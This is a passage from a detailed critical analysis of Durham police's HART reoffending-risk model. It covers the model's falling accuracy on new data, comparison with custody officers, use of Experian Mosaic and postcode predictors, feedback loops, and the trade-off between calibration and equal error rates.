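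HART produced more false alarms and more misses, so it had become worse at telling the two groups apart. A model that had only become more cautious would have produced more false alarms but fewer misses.

The balance between the errors also changed. On the training data, HART made 2.8 false high-risk forecasts for every serious offence it missed, but in 2013 it made 2.2. By the designers' own measure, the model had become less cautious where it matters most for public safety.

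The ratio of all cautious errors to all dangerous errors rose from 1.94 to 2.26. (Urwin's text gives 2.56, but her table and the underlying percentages give 2.26.) The increase came from the boundary between low and moderate risk, where the ratio rose from 1.6 to 2.3. The balance of errors that Durham had chosen therefore changed when the model was tested on a year of new data.

In 2013 HART gave 1,821 high labels that no serious offence followed and 931 that one did, or almost two false alarms for each correct forecast. On the training data the ratio was close to one. A force willing to accept only one false alarm for each serious reoffender it caught would have done better in 2013 without the high label. For a force willing to accept two, the label was worth almost nothing, and for one willing to accept three, it was still worth having. Durham's weighting had produced three cautious errors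 for each dangerous one between moderate and high, so the force could defend the label by its own values, though by a much smaller margin than it had expected.

Pugh and Douglas compare a prisoner denied parole because of a wrong forecast with a suspect kept in custody for the same reason. The prisoner serves the rest of a sentence that was proportionate anyway, but the suspect has not been convicted and is detained unjustly. Durham's false alarms did less harm than unjust detention, because people lost the chance to join Checkpoint but kept their liberty.

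Checkpoint's entry rules also change which dangerous error was the worst. Only people with a moderate label could enter the programme, so those whom HART would have helped towards diversion shortly before a serious offence were mostly among the 726 with moderate labels. That group was nearly seven times as large as the group of 108 on which the designers based their defence. Some of the 726 would have failed other entry criteria, such as the list of eligible offences, but Urwin's figures do not show how many.

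Durham could have learned more from the same data. Kent and colleagues ask developers to report a tool's accuracy at every possible cut-off, so that a force can see the effect of choosing a different balance of errors. They also ask for calibration, which checks whether scores match the real frequency of outcomes. Durham could have done something close to both with HART's votes. The 2013 file recorded how many of the 509 trees had voted for each label, so Urwin could have shown whether a high label with 400 votes was right more often than one with 230. She printed the votes for only nine cases.

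### Why accuracy fell

Urwin's two explanations are that any forecasting model does worse on new data and that crime in Durham was changing. Violence against the person began to rise as a share of recorded crime during 2013 and continued to rise through 2014 and 2015, while the share of sexual offences rose steeply and theft stayed level. HART had learned from data for 2008 to 2012, so it was applying the patterns of those years to a different period, a problem usually called drift.

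Drift probably played some part, but these trends explain less than they seem to. They describe recorded crime, which can rise because there are more offences, more victims come forward or the police record more of what victims tell them. HART instead forecast later arrests of people who had been in custody, and on that measure 2013 was not unusual. Serious offences within two years averaged 0.159 per custody event, higher than in three of the five training years but lower than the 0.171 of 2008. The share of custody events followed by a serious offence rose only from 11.2% to 11.9%.

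The precision of the high label is also hard to reconcile with a simple increase in serious crime. If the same kinds of people had been committing more serious offences, more of HART's high labels would have proved correct, but the proportion fell from nearly half to a third. Either the police must have gone on to arrest different kinds of people for serious offences, or the training estimate was too high.

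Both explanations are plausible. The rise in sexual offences fits the first, since a person with no criminal record may be arrested for one. Two of the three dangerous errors among Urwin's case studies were of this kind, though three cases are too few to settle the question. The training estimate of accuracy would probably be too high if the out-of-bag method had tested trees on people already in their training data.

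When Barnes and a colleague tested their earlier Philadelphia probation tool on fresh data, its overall accuracy fell by 8.3 points to 57.8%, and its detection rate for high-risk people fell from 61.4% to 35%. HART's falls were smaller, at 5.7 and about 20 points. But the Philadelphia test used records nearly ten years older than the data behind that model, whereas Durham's test year came immediately after the training period, which should have suited HART.

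HART made more high and moderate forecasts under the new conditions. Urwin writes that the model "responded" to those conditions, but it could not adapt because its 509 trees were fixed before the test began. The extra high forecasts more likely arose because more of the people arrested in 2013 had the sort of record that the trees associated with serious offending.

### Retraining

HART's accuracy seems to have kept falling. Barnes's later study followed people who came into custody between September 2016 and October 2017, and Thompson reports that HART was right 53.8% of the time, nearly 15 points below the training estimate. The two tests may not be strictly comparable, because the later one covered only cases in which a custody officer had also made a forecast, and at least the early part of it left out people under 18. Even so, one would expect a decline, since the model's newest training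 case was almost four years old when the study began.

The usual remedy is to retrain the model on recent records, and Urwin suggested that the force consider how often to do so and what it would cost. *UK police are using AI to inform custodial decisions*, a 2018 WIRED UK article, quotes a September 2017 draft paper saying that the force was refreshing HART with newer data. The people in Barnes's later study therefore probably got their labels from the original version. A refreshed model would have needed its own test, because the 2013 results apply only to the original.

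Retraining can never bring such a model fully up to date. HART forecast two years ahead, so a custody event could not be used for training until its two-year outcome was known. After a change in police priorities, it would take two years to get the first events followed up entirely under the new priorities. A shorter forecast would reduce this delay but miss people who offend later. A one-year forecast would have missed the murder in Urwin's ninth case.

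Kent and colleagues describe a harder problem: using a tool changes the records that will be used to train its successor. If police closely watch someone forecast as high risk and no offence follows, the forecast counts as a false alarm, even if the police attention prevented the offence.

In Durham the same problem would have affected the moderate label. Suppose Checkpoint worked, and a man who would otherwise have reoffended did not. His record would show a moderate forecast and no new offence. A model trained on enough records like his would learn to label similar people low risk, which would exclude them from the programme that had helped him. Only a few hundred people entered through the trial route, so the effect on a model built from about 100,000 events would have been tiny, but it would have grown if Durham had expanded Checkpoint as it hoped to.

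Kent and colleagues reject switching the tool off for a while to get clean data, because that would let preventable harm happen. They think trials that randomise whole groups instead of individuals might separate the effect of the forecast from the effect of the help, but these would need substantial resources and national approval.

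## HART compared with custody officers

A forecast that is wrong nearly four times in ten may still be worth having if custody officers do worse without it. Durham began to test this in September 2016 by having officers record their own predictions while the software hid HART's. Urwin calls this "wilful blindness" because officers could neither copy the forecast nor react against it. The screen showed officers two questions, one about any new arrest and one about a serious one. Yes to both counted as a forecast of high risk, yes to only the first as moderate, and no to the first as low.

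Urwin's thesis covers the first seven weeks and 888 cases. Officers answered the questions about 80% of the time. Some had trouble with the software, and some were reluctant to add to a long list of tasks. Urwin left out everyone under 18 because of other research in the force. She warns that officers may have skipped the people they found hardest to judge, which would have made the sample less representative.

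### How often they agreed

The table shows the number of cases for each pair of forecasts, calculated from Urwin's percentages.

| | Officer said high | Officer said moderate | Officer said low | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HART high | 14 | 102 | 18 | 134 (15.1%) |
| HART moderate | 31 | 354 | 118 | 503 (56.6%) |
| HART low | 12 | 108 | 131 | 251 (28.3%) |
| Total | 57 (6.4%) | 564 (63.5%) | 267 (30.1%) | 888 |

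The two forecasts matched in 499 cases, or 56.2%. (A slightly later count by Oswald and colleagues gives 55.5%.) Much of this agreement could be due to chance, because HART and the officers both rated more than half of all people moderate risk. Given the totals in the table, unrelated forecasts would match in about 45% of cases. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure that is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, is about 0.2.

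HART and the custody officers disagreed most about high risk. Of the 134 cases that HART rated high risk, officers gave only 14 the same rating (10.5%). Those 14 made up 24.6% of the 57 cases that officers rated high risk. The two forecasts rarely contradicted each other completely, with one high and the other low in 30 cases.

Entry to Checkpoint depended on a moderate risk forecast. In 359 cases, or 40%, either HART or the officers forecast moderate risk, but not both. Using HART's forecasts would have made 149 people eligible whom the officers did not rate as moderate, and excluded 210 whom they did.

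### Why officers rarely said high

Urwin suggests that officers chose moderate forecasts to avoid a serious mistake in either direction. A low forecast might leave a future victim unprotected, and a high one might do lasting harm to the person under arrest. Oswald and colleagues likewise write that officers avoided both extremes. The table supports this for high forecasts, but officers forecast low risk slightly more often than HART did.

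Another possible explanation is the wording of the questions. An officer asked "do you think" someone will commit a serious offence would naturally say yes only if it seemed more likely than not, which is true of very few arrested people. Durham had weighted HART to give a high label at a much lower level of risk, and in the 2013 test only a third of its high labels proved right. An officer who put a man's chance of a serious offence at one in three could therefore answer no while HART labelled him high, even though their estimates of the risk matched.

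Urwin says that officers did not seem to weigh errors as the model did. But the questions did not specify how many false alarms the force would accept to avoid one missed serious offence. Part of the disagreement between officers and HART therefore reflects Durham's policy on errors rather than how well either could judge people.

### The two-year follow-up

Barnes checked both HART's and the officers' forecasts for people who came into custody between September 2016 and October 2017. Thompson reported the preliminary results in January 2022.

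| Measure, as reported | HART | Custody officers |
|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 53.8% | 52.2% |
| Low-risk forecasts that proved right | 78.8% | 66.5% |
| People later brought back for a serious offence who "had been at high risk" | 89.8% | 81.2% |

*AI can predict reoffending, university study finds* (Walker, 2022), a local news report from the same day, has almost the same wording, so both articles probably reproduce a press release. According to both, Barnes would publish a full report later, but none seems to have appeared. In June 2026, Kent and colleagues still relied on the 2018 article to describe how HART worked. The press accounts do not give the number of cases or the full tables of forecasts and outcomes, so the results are hard to check.

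HART's overall accuracy was only 1.6 percentage points higher than the officers'. The two forecasts differed in more than 40% of cases, so a gap this small could easily be due to chance unless the study covered roughly 5,000 cases. If officers had kept up the pace of the first seven weeks, it would have covered about 7,000. The evidence that HART was more accurate overall is therefore weak.

HART's advantage on low-risk forecasts is much larger, at more than 12 points. In the first 888 cases, officers and HART used the low label about equally often, so HART's advantage does not seem to come just from using it more sparingly. HART was better at picking out people whom the police would not arrest again.

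If both kept using the labels as they had in those first cases, about 44% of HART's high and moderate forecasts would have been right, compared with 46% of officers'. This is unsurprising, because Durham chose to accept some false alarms when it built HART, and overall accuracy counts all errors equally. A fairer comparison would weight the errors as Durham did, but that would require the unpublished tables.

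The study may also have been unfair to the officers. Someone whom an officer thought dangerous was presumably more likely to face remand or strict bail conditions. If those measures prevented an offence, the officer's forecast counted as a mistake. HART's forecasts were hidden, so they could not affect bail or remand. However, officers had the advantage of being able to talk to the person and look up national police records.

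The officers may also not have been blind to HART's forecasts for the whole period, since Durham seems to have begun showing them the label sometime between May and December 2017. If some officers saw the label before making their own forecast, their results would have moved closer to HART's, and the study would have understated the difference.

### The 89.8% figure

Taken literally, the last row of the table means that HART had labelled 89.8% of the people who later committed serious offences as high risk, and officers had labelled 81.2%. The press accounts almost certainly misdescribe these figures.

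Officers forecast high risk in 6.4% of the first 888 cases. In 2013, a serious offence followed 11.9% of custody events. If that rate still held, officers could have identified at most 54% of the people later arrested for a serious offence, even if all their high-risk forecasts had been correct.

The overlap between the two forecasts makes the literal reading even less plausible. If HART had labelled 89.8% of these people high and officers had labelled 81.2% high, at least 71% must have received both labels. But both forecasts were high in only 14 of the 888 cases (1.6%), so on that reading serious offences could have followed no more than 2.2% of custody events, less than a fifth of the 2013 rate. Officers might have forecast high more often after the first seven weeks, but the increase would have had to be very large for the literal reading to hold.

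Two other measures would fit the numbers:

- **Serious reoffenders who did not get a low label.** In 2013 HART gave a high or moderate label to 93.9% of the people whom police later arrested for a serious offence, so 89.8% would be a modest decline.
- **High forecasts followed by any new arrest.** This is the measure behind the BBC's "88%".

The first reading is more likely because the press accounts describe a percentage of the people who were brought back for a serious offence. On that reading, HART gave a low label to 10.2% of these people and officers gave one to 18.8%. Durham most wanted to avoid this error, so this would be HART's best result against the officers. HART would also have made the error more often than in 2013, when it gave a low label to 6.1% of such people.

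If the figures instead count the high forecasts followed by any new arrest, they do not measure how well either forecaster identified future serious offenders.

### Was HART no better than a coin flip?

HART chose between three outcomes, so picking a label at random would be right a third of the time. Randomly assigning labels in the same proportions as HART did would have been right in about 40% of cases, if outcomes were distributed as they were in 2013. HART's accuracy rate was 53.8%, which Fair Trials called "no better than a guess, or flipping a coin". That comparison would make sense if HART had chosen between two equally common outcomes.

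Labelling everyone moderate is a harder method to beat. If the share of moderate outcomes was about the same as in 2013, HART beat it by five to six points, down from more than 14. Fair Trials was therefore wrong about the coin toss, but its complaint about HART's accuracy was reasonable. The same complaint applies to the custody officers, whose 52.2% accuracy Fair Trials did not mention.

### The case for forecasts over unaided judgement

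HART's designers argued that it had learned from far more cases than any officer could. In the University of Cambridge's *Helping police make custody decisions using artificial intelligence*, Sherman asks readers to imagine an officer with the benefit of 100,000 previous custody decisions. Barnes adds that no human mind could combine so many pieces of information. In his preliminary report, he writes that an officer would take decades to see that many cases and that each officer develops different rules in that time, whereas HART applied the same rules to everyone.

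Officers also have few opportunities to learn from their mistakes, because they may never hear what a person did in the two years after release. Urwin cites the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, who argue that expert intuition can be trusted only when the environment has regular patterns and the expert has had the chance to learn them.

Urwin also suggests that vivid cases distort officers' judgement. If a man on bail committed a serious assault and the press reported it, officers would remember him when they made later decisions. This may well happen, but it would probably make officers overestimate danger, whereas in the blind exercise they forecast serious offences about half as often as such offences had occurred in 2013.

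HART would always give the same label to two people with the same data, whereas two officers might not. This argument from consistency is harder to assess because the exercise did not ask several officers to judge the same person, so it could not measure how much they differed. Consistency is also valuable only if the rules are good, because a mistaken rule in HART affected everyone it scored, whereas an officer's mistaken belief affects only the people that officer deals with.

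Research in other fields strongly favours statistical forecasts. Urwin traces the debate to the American psychologist Paul Meehl, who in 1954 found that 19 of 20 studies supported statistical methods over expert judgement. A 2000 review of 136 studies found only eight in which experts did better, usually because they had more information. Custody officers also had more information than HART but seem to have done no better.

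The most relevant evidence is a meta-analysis by Viljoen, Goossens and colleagues (2025). *Are risk assessment tools more accurate than unstructured judgments* combined 31 studies that directly compared risk tools with unstructured judgement, covering 45,673 judgements. The tools were significantly better at predicting violent offending, sexual offending and offending of any kind. This result held across populations and settings, and after the researchers allowed for the risk of bias in the studies.

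Kent and colleagues rely on this evidence when they argue that an imperfect tool is often better than none, even if it improves reliability, fairness and accuracy only slightly. They also discuss a well-known 2018 study in which people with no training predicted reoffending as well as COMPAS, a commercial tool used in the American justice system, but consider the study's methods weak. Police judgement has done badly in other settings. In one study of a standard questionnaire for domestic abuse cases, officers' risk predictions were not much better than chance.

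However, *Risk assessment tools used at the policing stage* (Ryland, Burghart and colleagues, 2025), a review of tools that police use to predict crime and health outcomes, concluded that the evidence does not support routine use of most of them, although some newer ones, built on large datasets, do better. Both reviews can be right, because a tool can beat unaided judgement and still make too many mistakes for the decision at hand. In the Durham follow-up, HART was clearly better than custody officers at identifying people at low risk, but those people could not enter Checkpoint through the trial.

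### The trial that probably never ran

The blind exercise compared HART with officers, but Durham never proposed to let HART decide alone. The force needed to know whether officers made better decisions when they could see the forecast. The experiment Sherman described to the BBC in 2017 would have tested this by showing forecasts only in randomly chosen cases.

It probably never took place. The University of Cambridge's later article mentions only the randomised trial of Checkpoint, which did not test HART. Barnes gave a talk titled "Live results from Durham" at a Cambridge conference, published in July 2018 with Routledge, Urwin and Barnes (2018), in *Evidence Based Policing in Durham*. At that point, nobody in the blind exercise had completed the two-year follow-up. The 2022 press accounts say the research project was complete but describe only the comparison between officers' forecasts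 and HART's.

Without such a trial, HART's effect on officers' decisions is unknown. In the blind exercise, officers disagreed with it in 44% of all cases and with nine in ten of its high labels. Although Durham described HART as advisory, its effect once officers could see the label could have ranged from none, if they always kept to their own view, to in effect making the decision, if they always accepted the label.

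### Following and overriding a forecast

Urwin wrote in 2016 that officers might use the forecast when it confirmed what they already thought and disregard it when it did not. In that case, the forecast would have made officers more confident without making them more accurate. Barnes hoped that the forecasts would "challenge" officers who disagreed with them, which could work only if officers sometimes changed their minds.

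Oswald and colleagues expected officers to override HART frequently because they would have information the model lacked. The evidence on whether overriding helps is mixed. Kent and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Guay and Parent, who found that professionals' changes to a tool's scores made its predictions less accurate overall, and that lowering a score reduced accuracy more than raising it. The legal scholar Christopher Slobogin uses such evidence to argue that professionals should not adjust a well-validated tool at all. Others, including Fazel, one of Kent's co-authors, think professional judgement is still necessary because no tool captures everything about a person.

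Kent and colleagues recommend that professionals depart from a score only because of information the tool has not used. In Durham, an officer who found a robbery conviction from Newcastle in the national records would have had a good reason to raise a man's label, since HART had no data from other forces. An officer who raised it because of the man's long record in Durham would have counted the same information twice. To tell the difference, officers needed to know what information HART used, but they saw only the label.

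Officers may also make the opposite error and follow a label they believe is wrong, because they fear being blamed if they ignore it and someone gets hurt. Kent and colleagues therefore want forces to record the reason for each override, and to track how often officers override a tool and whether they raise or lower the risk rating. Urwin had no such figures to give the MPs in December 2017.

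## Postcodes, Mosaic profiles and racial bias

A custody officer who sees one forecast at a time cannot tell whether a model overestimates the risk for some ethnic groups, because the pattern appears only across many cases. Durham's main protection against this was to leave ethnicity out of the model. In 2017 Urwin told UKAuthority that ethnic background was not among HART's predictors, and that the model used only the first four characters of a postcode so that nobody could identify a person's street.

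A model can indirectly use a characteristic that has been left out of its inputs, because other inputs can act as proxies that carry information about it. Suppose most of a county's South Asian residents live in two postcode areas, and police there arrest people more readily than elsewhere. A decision tree that separates those two areas from the rest will give their residents higher risk forecasts, although it has no record of anyone's ethnicity. Kent and colleagues think complex machine-learning models are especially prone to this, and give HART as their example. These models can combine several weak clues, such as area, age and type of offence, into a strong one.

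### Arrests, intelligence reports and postcodes

Most of HART's predictors described a person's past offending, which in practice meant arrests. If police arrest members of one ethnic group more readily for the same conduct, those people will have longer records, more recent arrests and a younger age at first offence, all of which raised the forecast risk. Urwin accepted that criminal history could be a proxy for race, particularly in the United States. Allan Brimicombe, a crime data specialist at the University of East London, told a conference in 2017 that 65 to 70% of the data items used to score risk would correlate strongly with race in America. His figure does not apply to County Durham, which has a very different population and history of policing.

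The number of intelligence reports was probably the predictor most exposed to officers' prejudices, because an officer can file a report on much weaker grounds than an arrest requires. Urwin notes that critics regard police intelligence as guesswork, speculation and hearsay, yet HART counted every report alike. If officers wrote more reports about people from a minority, those people's counts would rise even if every report was wrong. This worry is realistic because black people were heavily over-represented on the Metropolitan Police's gangs database, which also relied on intelligence.

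Urwin tested directly whether HART's labels were linked to postcode. Using the 2013 data, she compared the labels across 28 categories: the 25 most common postcode areas and three that appear to cover missing, other local and outside addresses. The chi-squared statistic was 1,611 with 54 degrees of freedom. It would average about 54 if label and area were unrelated, so chance cannot explain the result. Urwin also ranked the areas by their share of high labels, but deliberately removed the postcodes from the chart.

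This is strong evidence of a link, but the link was only moderate. Chi-squared grows with the number of cases, here 14,882. Cramér's V, which corrects for this and runs from 0 to 1, is about 0.23. Even that may be too high, because the same people were often arrested several times from the same address. The test also cannot show that the postcode caused any of the difference. If people with long records were concentrated in a few areas, those areas would have had more high labels even if HART had ignored addresses.

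Postcode was only one of 34 predictors, but it could change a close forecast, such as the one in Urwin's case studies where the low-risk category won by two votes.

### What Mosaic contained

HART's other geographical input was the Mosaic code. Mosaic grew out of research on urban deprivation that Richard Webber began in the 1970s. He later left academia for marketing, and Experian's Mosaic appeared in 1986. By 2018 it sorted the British population into 66 types.

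In December 2016, Urwin listed the Mosaic code among HART's predictors but described it only as a "socio-geo-demographic code" for County Durham. The privacy campaign group Big Brother Watch traced the code to Experian and explained what it was. The group's *Police use Experian Marketing Data for AI Custody Decisions*, published on 6 April 2018, reported that Durham had paid Experian £45,913, including £25,913 for Mosaic. An Experian presentation described a database of 850 million pieces of information on all 50 million adults in the UK, including family names linked to ethnicity, benefit claims, health data, exam results, energy use, the ratio of gardens to buildings, and material taken from a pregnancy advice website.

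The names and descriptions of the Mosaic types caused most of the outrage. After the criticism, Experian renamed several types, and Big Brother Watch (2019) compared the old and new versions.

| Name in 2018 | Experian's description, in brief | Name by June 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Asian Heritage | Large extended families in areas with a strong South Asian tradition | Large Family Living |
| Crowded Kaleidoscope | Multicultural households with children in overcrowded social flats | City Diversity |
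| Disconnected Youth | Young people in cheap housing trying to get a foothold in work | Youthful Endeavours |
| Childcare Squeeze | Younger families struggling to cover the costs of a modest home | Economical Families |

In the full profiles, Experian wrote that people in the "Asian Heritage" group, when they had jobs, generally did low-paid routine work in transport or food service. Gizmodo reported that this group usually meant families with ties to Pakistan and Bangladesh. Experian also attached typical first names to its types, such as Abdi and Asha for "Crowded Kaleidoscope" and Liam and Chelsea for "Disconnected Youth".

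These names and descriptions could not affect a forecast, because HART's trees used the code only as a category. If people in one category had been arrested again more often between 2008 and 2012, the trees would have raised the forecasts for that category whatever Experian called it. The new names therefore would not have made HART any fairer.

It is also unclear whether HART ever used the "Asian Heritage" category. The model recognised the 28 most common Mosaic types in County Durham, which Urwin does not list. Since 97% of people arrested in the county were white, a type defined by South Asian neighbourhoods may well not have been among the 28. Big Brother Watch had shown that the force bought a product containing ethnic categories and used the product's codes in its model. Fair Trials went further than this evidence allows when it wrote in 2022 that Durham had profiled thousands of people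 "using racist stereotypes".

The evidence of bias against poorer people is stronger. Mosaic types such as "Low Income Workers" and "Families with Needs" describe poverty directly, and some of them were probably common in a former coalfield county like Durham. HART's designers wrote in a 2017 draft of their article that predictors such as postcode "could be viewed as indirectly related to measures of community deprivation".

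### Durham's reply and the end of Mosaic

Urwin, answering for the force, said it had bought Mosaic to understand its communities better and improve its engagement with them. She confirmed that the code was one of the variables in HART's "initial model", and stressed that the custody sergeant made the final decision. Her answer explains why the force had a contract with Experian, but not why a marketing classification belonged in a forecast of reoffending. In the BBC's *Durham police criticised over 'crude' profiling*, Experian replied that charities and many other organisations used the same data, and that its descriptions went through several stages of approval.

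The designers had planned a change before the campaign began. Big Brother Watch's *A Closer Look at Experian Big Data and Artificial Intelligence* (2018), which appeared the same day as the investigation, quotes the 2017 draft, in which they wrote that they were refreshing HART and aimed to remove one of its two postcode predictors, without specifying which. In *AI profiling*, a comment published in March 2018, the Northumbria University criminologist Rowe (2018) wrote that concern about discrimination against poor people had forced Durham to alter the algorithm. *UK police are using AI to inform custodial decisions* reported the same change, and Privacy International's *Durham Constabulary experiments with predictive policing* described the removal of some postcode information as still under way.

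After a long dispute over a freedom of information request, Big Brother Watch learned that Durham had dropped Mosaic less than three weeks after the group's investigation, before the end of April 2018. The group credits its own campaign. The earlier plan suggests that Durham would have dropped one of the two predictors anyway, though the publicity may have affected which one or how soon. The postcode area probably stayed, since the plan was to remove only one.

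Much of the other evidence about HART probably concerns the version that used Mosaic, which Durham dropped in 2018. Urwin's test of the 2013 data used that version, and Barnes's later comparison with custody officers almost certainly did too, because it covered people arrested up to October 2017. Most people in the Checkpoint trial, which recruited until spring 2018, probably also entered it on the basis of a forecast that used Mosaic. Fair Trials describes the Experian profiles at length and notes that Durham kept using HART until 2021, but does not mention that the force had dropped Mosaic by then.

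Removing a predictor from a random forest normally means rebuilding the forest, because many branches in the old trees depend on that predictor. Durham does not seem to have published a test of the rebuilt model, so nobody outside the project can tell whether it became fairer or less accurate.

### The feedback loop

The designers' 2017 draft also described how using postcodes could make a model's errors reinforce themselves. If police respond to forecasts by concentrating on the highest-risk postcode areas, they will arrest more people there than in areas they don't target. Those arrests then become outcomes used to train the next version of the model, leading to what the draft called "an ever-deepening cycle of increased police attention".

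An invented example shows how this could happen. Eastside and Westside each have 1,000 people who have been in custody, and in each area 400 of them reoffend within two years. The force sends 20 patrols to Eastside and 10 to Westside. Each patrol in an area adds 2.5 percentage points to the chance that police catch someone who reoffends there.

| Round | Area | Patrols | People who reoffend | Chance of arrest | Recorded as reoffending |
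|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Eastside | 20 | 400 | 50% | 200 |
| 1 | Westside | 10 | 400 | 25% | 100 |
| 2 | Eastside | 25 | 400 | 62.5% | 250 |
| 2 | Westside | 5 | 400 | 12.5% | 50 |

A model trained on the first round of arrests would give Eastside residents twice the risk of people in the other area, although both groups reoffend equally often. If the force then moved five patrols to Eastside, the gap in arrests would widen to five to one in the second round. The new figures would seem to confirm the original forecast and justify moving the remaining patrols.

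If the force divided its patrols in proportion to recorded reoffending, it would keep sending 20 to Eastside and 10 to Westside, and the two-to-one gap would persist without growing. The gap widens only when Eastside's share of patrols exceeds its share of recorded reoffending. *The risk of negative feedback loops in some weighted measures* (2024) makes a related argument, warning that police could reinforce ethnic disparities by deploying officers according to some indexes that weight crimes by the harm they cause.

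Durham did not use HART to direct patrols, so the loop in the draft was more a risk of wider use than a description of what the force did. But a similar loop could have affected individuals. Urwin suspected that showing officers a risk label would attract more police attention to the people who most affected community safety. If officers then watched a man with a high label more closely and filed more reports on him, his intelligence count would rise, and so would his next forecast. This would not require retraining the model, because HART used the current count each time he came into custody.

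Removing postcodes would not have stopped this or corrected the records that heavy policing had already produced. Suppose one man in Eastside and another in Westside each commit eight offences. At the first-round arrest rates, the man in Eastside will have about four on file and the other man about two. A model that has no data on where they live will still rate the first man as the greater risk.

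### Whether anyone tested for racial bias

No test of HART by ethnicity seems to have been published. Urwin compared the three risk groups by age, gender, criminal record and postcode, but not by ethnicity, which is also missing from her list of the variables in the data file. Press accounts of Barnes's later study, including Thompson's, don't give results by ethnicity either. Urwin's data file did include custody record numbers, so the force could presumably have looked up each person's recorded ethnicity.

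Urwin did not pursue the question, reasoning that racial bias might not apply in Durham because 97% of people arrested there were white. The other 3% accounted for only about 450 custody events in the 2013 data, of which perhaps 50 were followed by a serious offence. With so few cases, HART's measured detection rate could easily have been 13 percentage points above or below the true figure by chance. Separate results for black, Asian and other groups would have been even less reliable.

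A large bias would still have been visible. In 2013, HART gave a high label to about 14% of all the people whom police did not later arrest for a serious offence. At that rate, it would have given a high label in about 55 of the roughly 390 such events involving people who were not white. If its error rate for them had been twice as high, the number would have been about 110, a difference far too large to be chance. The training data would have allowed a better test, since 3% of 104,000 events is about 3,100.

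Kent and colleagues recommend checking whether a tool remains accurate in different subgroups, but acknowledge that some settings have too few cases for a reliable answer. In Durham, a check could have ruled out a large disparity but not a modest one. The force had a further reason to check because equality law required it to have due regard to the need to eliminate discrimination.

The question also matters to the people concerned, even though they were a small share of those arrested. If the arrested population stayed 97% white, about 370 of the 12,200 people HART assessed between 2016 and 2021 were not white. There is no direct evidence that HART treated them worse than white people with similar conduct, and no evidence that it treated them equally.

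### Why one score cannot be fair in every way

Even with ample data, anyone testing the model by ethnicity would have had to decide which kind of equality to look for. The best-known dispute over this concerns COMPAS, the American risk tool. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica examined the scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida. It found that Black people were almost twice as likely as white people to have been wrongly labelled high risk, while white people were more often wrongly labelled low risk. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that this was the natural result of applying unbiased scoring rules to groups whose scores were distributed differently.

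The two sides measured fairness differently. ProPublica compared error rates: how often the tool was wrong about people who reoffended and about people who did not. The defence of COMPAS relied on calibration, which requires a score to mean the same level of risk whichever group a person belongs to. An invented example with only two labels shows why the measures conflict. Half of the people in group A reoffend, compared with 30% of those in group B.

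| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People | 100 | 100 |
| People who reoffend | 50 | 30 |
| Labelled high | 75 | 25 |
| High labels that prove right | 45 of 75 (60%) | 15 of 25 (60%) |
| Labelled low | 25 | 75 |
| Low labels followed by an offence | 5 of 25 (20%) | 15 of 75 (20%) |
| People who do not reoffend but get a high label | 30 of 50 (60%) | 10 of 70 (14%) |
| People who reoffend but get a low label | 5 of 50 (10%) | 15 of 30 (50%) |

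The labels are perfectly calibrated, since a high label means a 60% risk in both groups and a low label means 20%. But a harmless person in group A is four times as likely to get a high label as a harmless person in group B.

Now suppose the builders equalise the error rates instead, so that in each group the model gives a high label to 80% of people who reoffend and 20% of those who do not. In group A, 40 of the 50 people labelled high will reoffend (80%), compared with 24 of 38 (63%) in group B. The same label now means a different risk in each group.

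The general rule is a short piece of algebra. Let *p* be the share of a group that reoffends, *v* the precision of the high label and *d* its detection rate. The share of harmless people who get a high label is then

*d* × *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − *v*)/*v*.

If *v* and *d* are the same for two groups but their reoffending rates, *p*, differ, this share must differ too, unless the label never produces a false alarm. Kent and colleagues, citing a 2016 paper by Kleinberg and others, conclude that a tool cannot normally achieve both calibration and equal error rates.

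They regard calibration as critically important, because without it officers have to work out for themselves what a label means for each kind of person. Their example is men and women, which is relevant in Durham because HART uses gender. Urwin's figures imply that HART gave a high-risk label to about 21% of the events involving men in 2013 and about 7% of those involving women. A model that ignored gender might have overestimated women's risk, as Kent and colleagues report that COMPAS did. Using a personal characteristic can therefore make forecasts more accurate for the group that has it. Oswald and colleagues ask whether using ethnic origin as an input could ever be justified, and want regulation to make such limits clear.

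When the outcome is arrest, a tool can also be well calibrated and still misstate how often people reoffend. In the first round of the example above, a tool that gave Eastside a 20% risk and Westside a 10% risk would be perfectly calibrated to the records, although 40% of people reoffended in both places. Passing a calibration test would not have shown that HART was free of bias, because the same policing produced both the predictors and the outcomes used to test it.

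### The designers' defence

Urwin's first argument for keeping a sensitive predictor is that removing it can make forecasts less accurate, and that the errors may harm victims. She takes an example from the American researchers Berk and Hyatt. In some parts of the United States, homicide by other young black men is the main cause of death among young black men. Leaving out a variable that helps to identify the people likely to kill could therefore lead to more deaths in the community that the omission was meant to protect. She concludes that each police force should decide whether a predictor's benefit outweighs the bias it may bring.

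This argument is serious for strong predictors but much weaker for Mosaic. Urwin herself writes that adding another predictor to a random forest may improve its accuracy only slightly. Most of HART's 34 predictors already concerned offending, and the postcode area already covered location, so the Mosaic code may have added very little. Durham could have measured the loss of accuracy by building the model with and without the code. The force dropped Mosaic within weeks, which suggests that it did not consider the code essential.

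Urwin also argues that biased forecasts should be compared with the judgements officers would otherwise make. Oswald and colleagues warn against holding algorithms to an idealistic standard. There is good evidence that unaided judgement is biased. Kent and colleagues cite research showing that assessors' political views affect their judgements of risk, and that such biases can vary with the gender and ethnicity of both the assessor and the person assessed.

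However, nobody has shown that HART was less biased than Durham's officers. The first 888 cases in which officers and HART made separate forecasts probably included fewer than 30 people who were not white, too few to show which was more biased. The comparison is also complicated because HART was trained on arrests that Durham's officers had made. If prejudice affected whom they arrested, the model could have reproduced it in the apparently neutral forecasts it gave custody officers.

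Big Brother Watch objects to the comparison for another reason. Urwin defended the algorithm's obscurity by telling the MPs that nobody can know what goes on in a custody officer's mind. The group replied that officers are accountable and must be able to explain their decisions, so regulators should scrutinise algorithms in the same way. An officer who treated people from one estate as more dangerous could at least be questioned about it, but an arrested person could not have known to ask whether a Mosaic code had affected the label.

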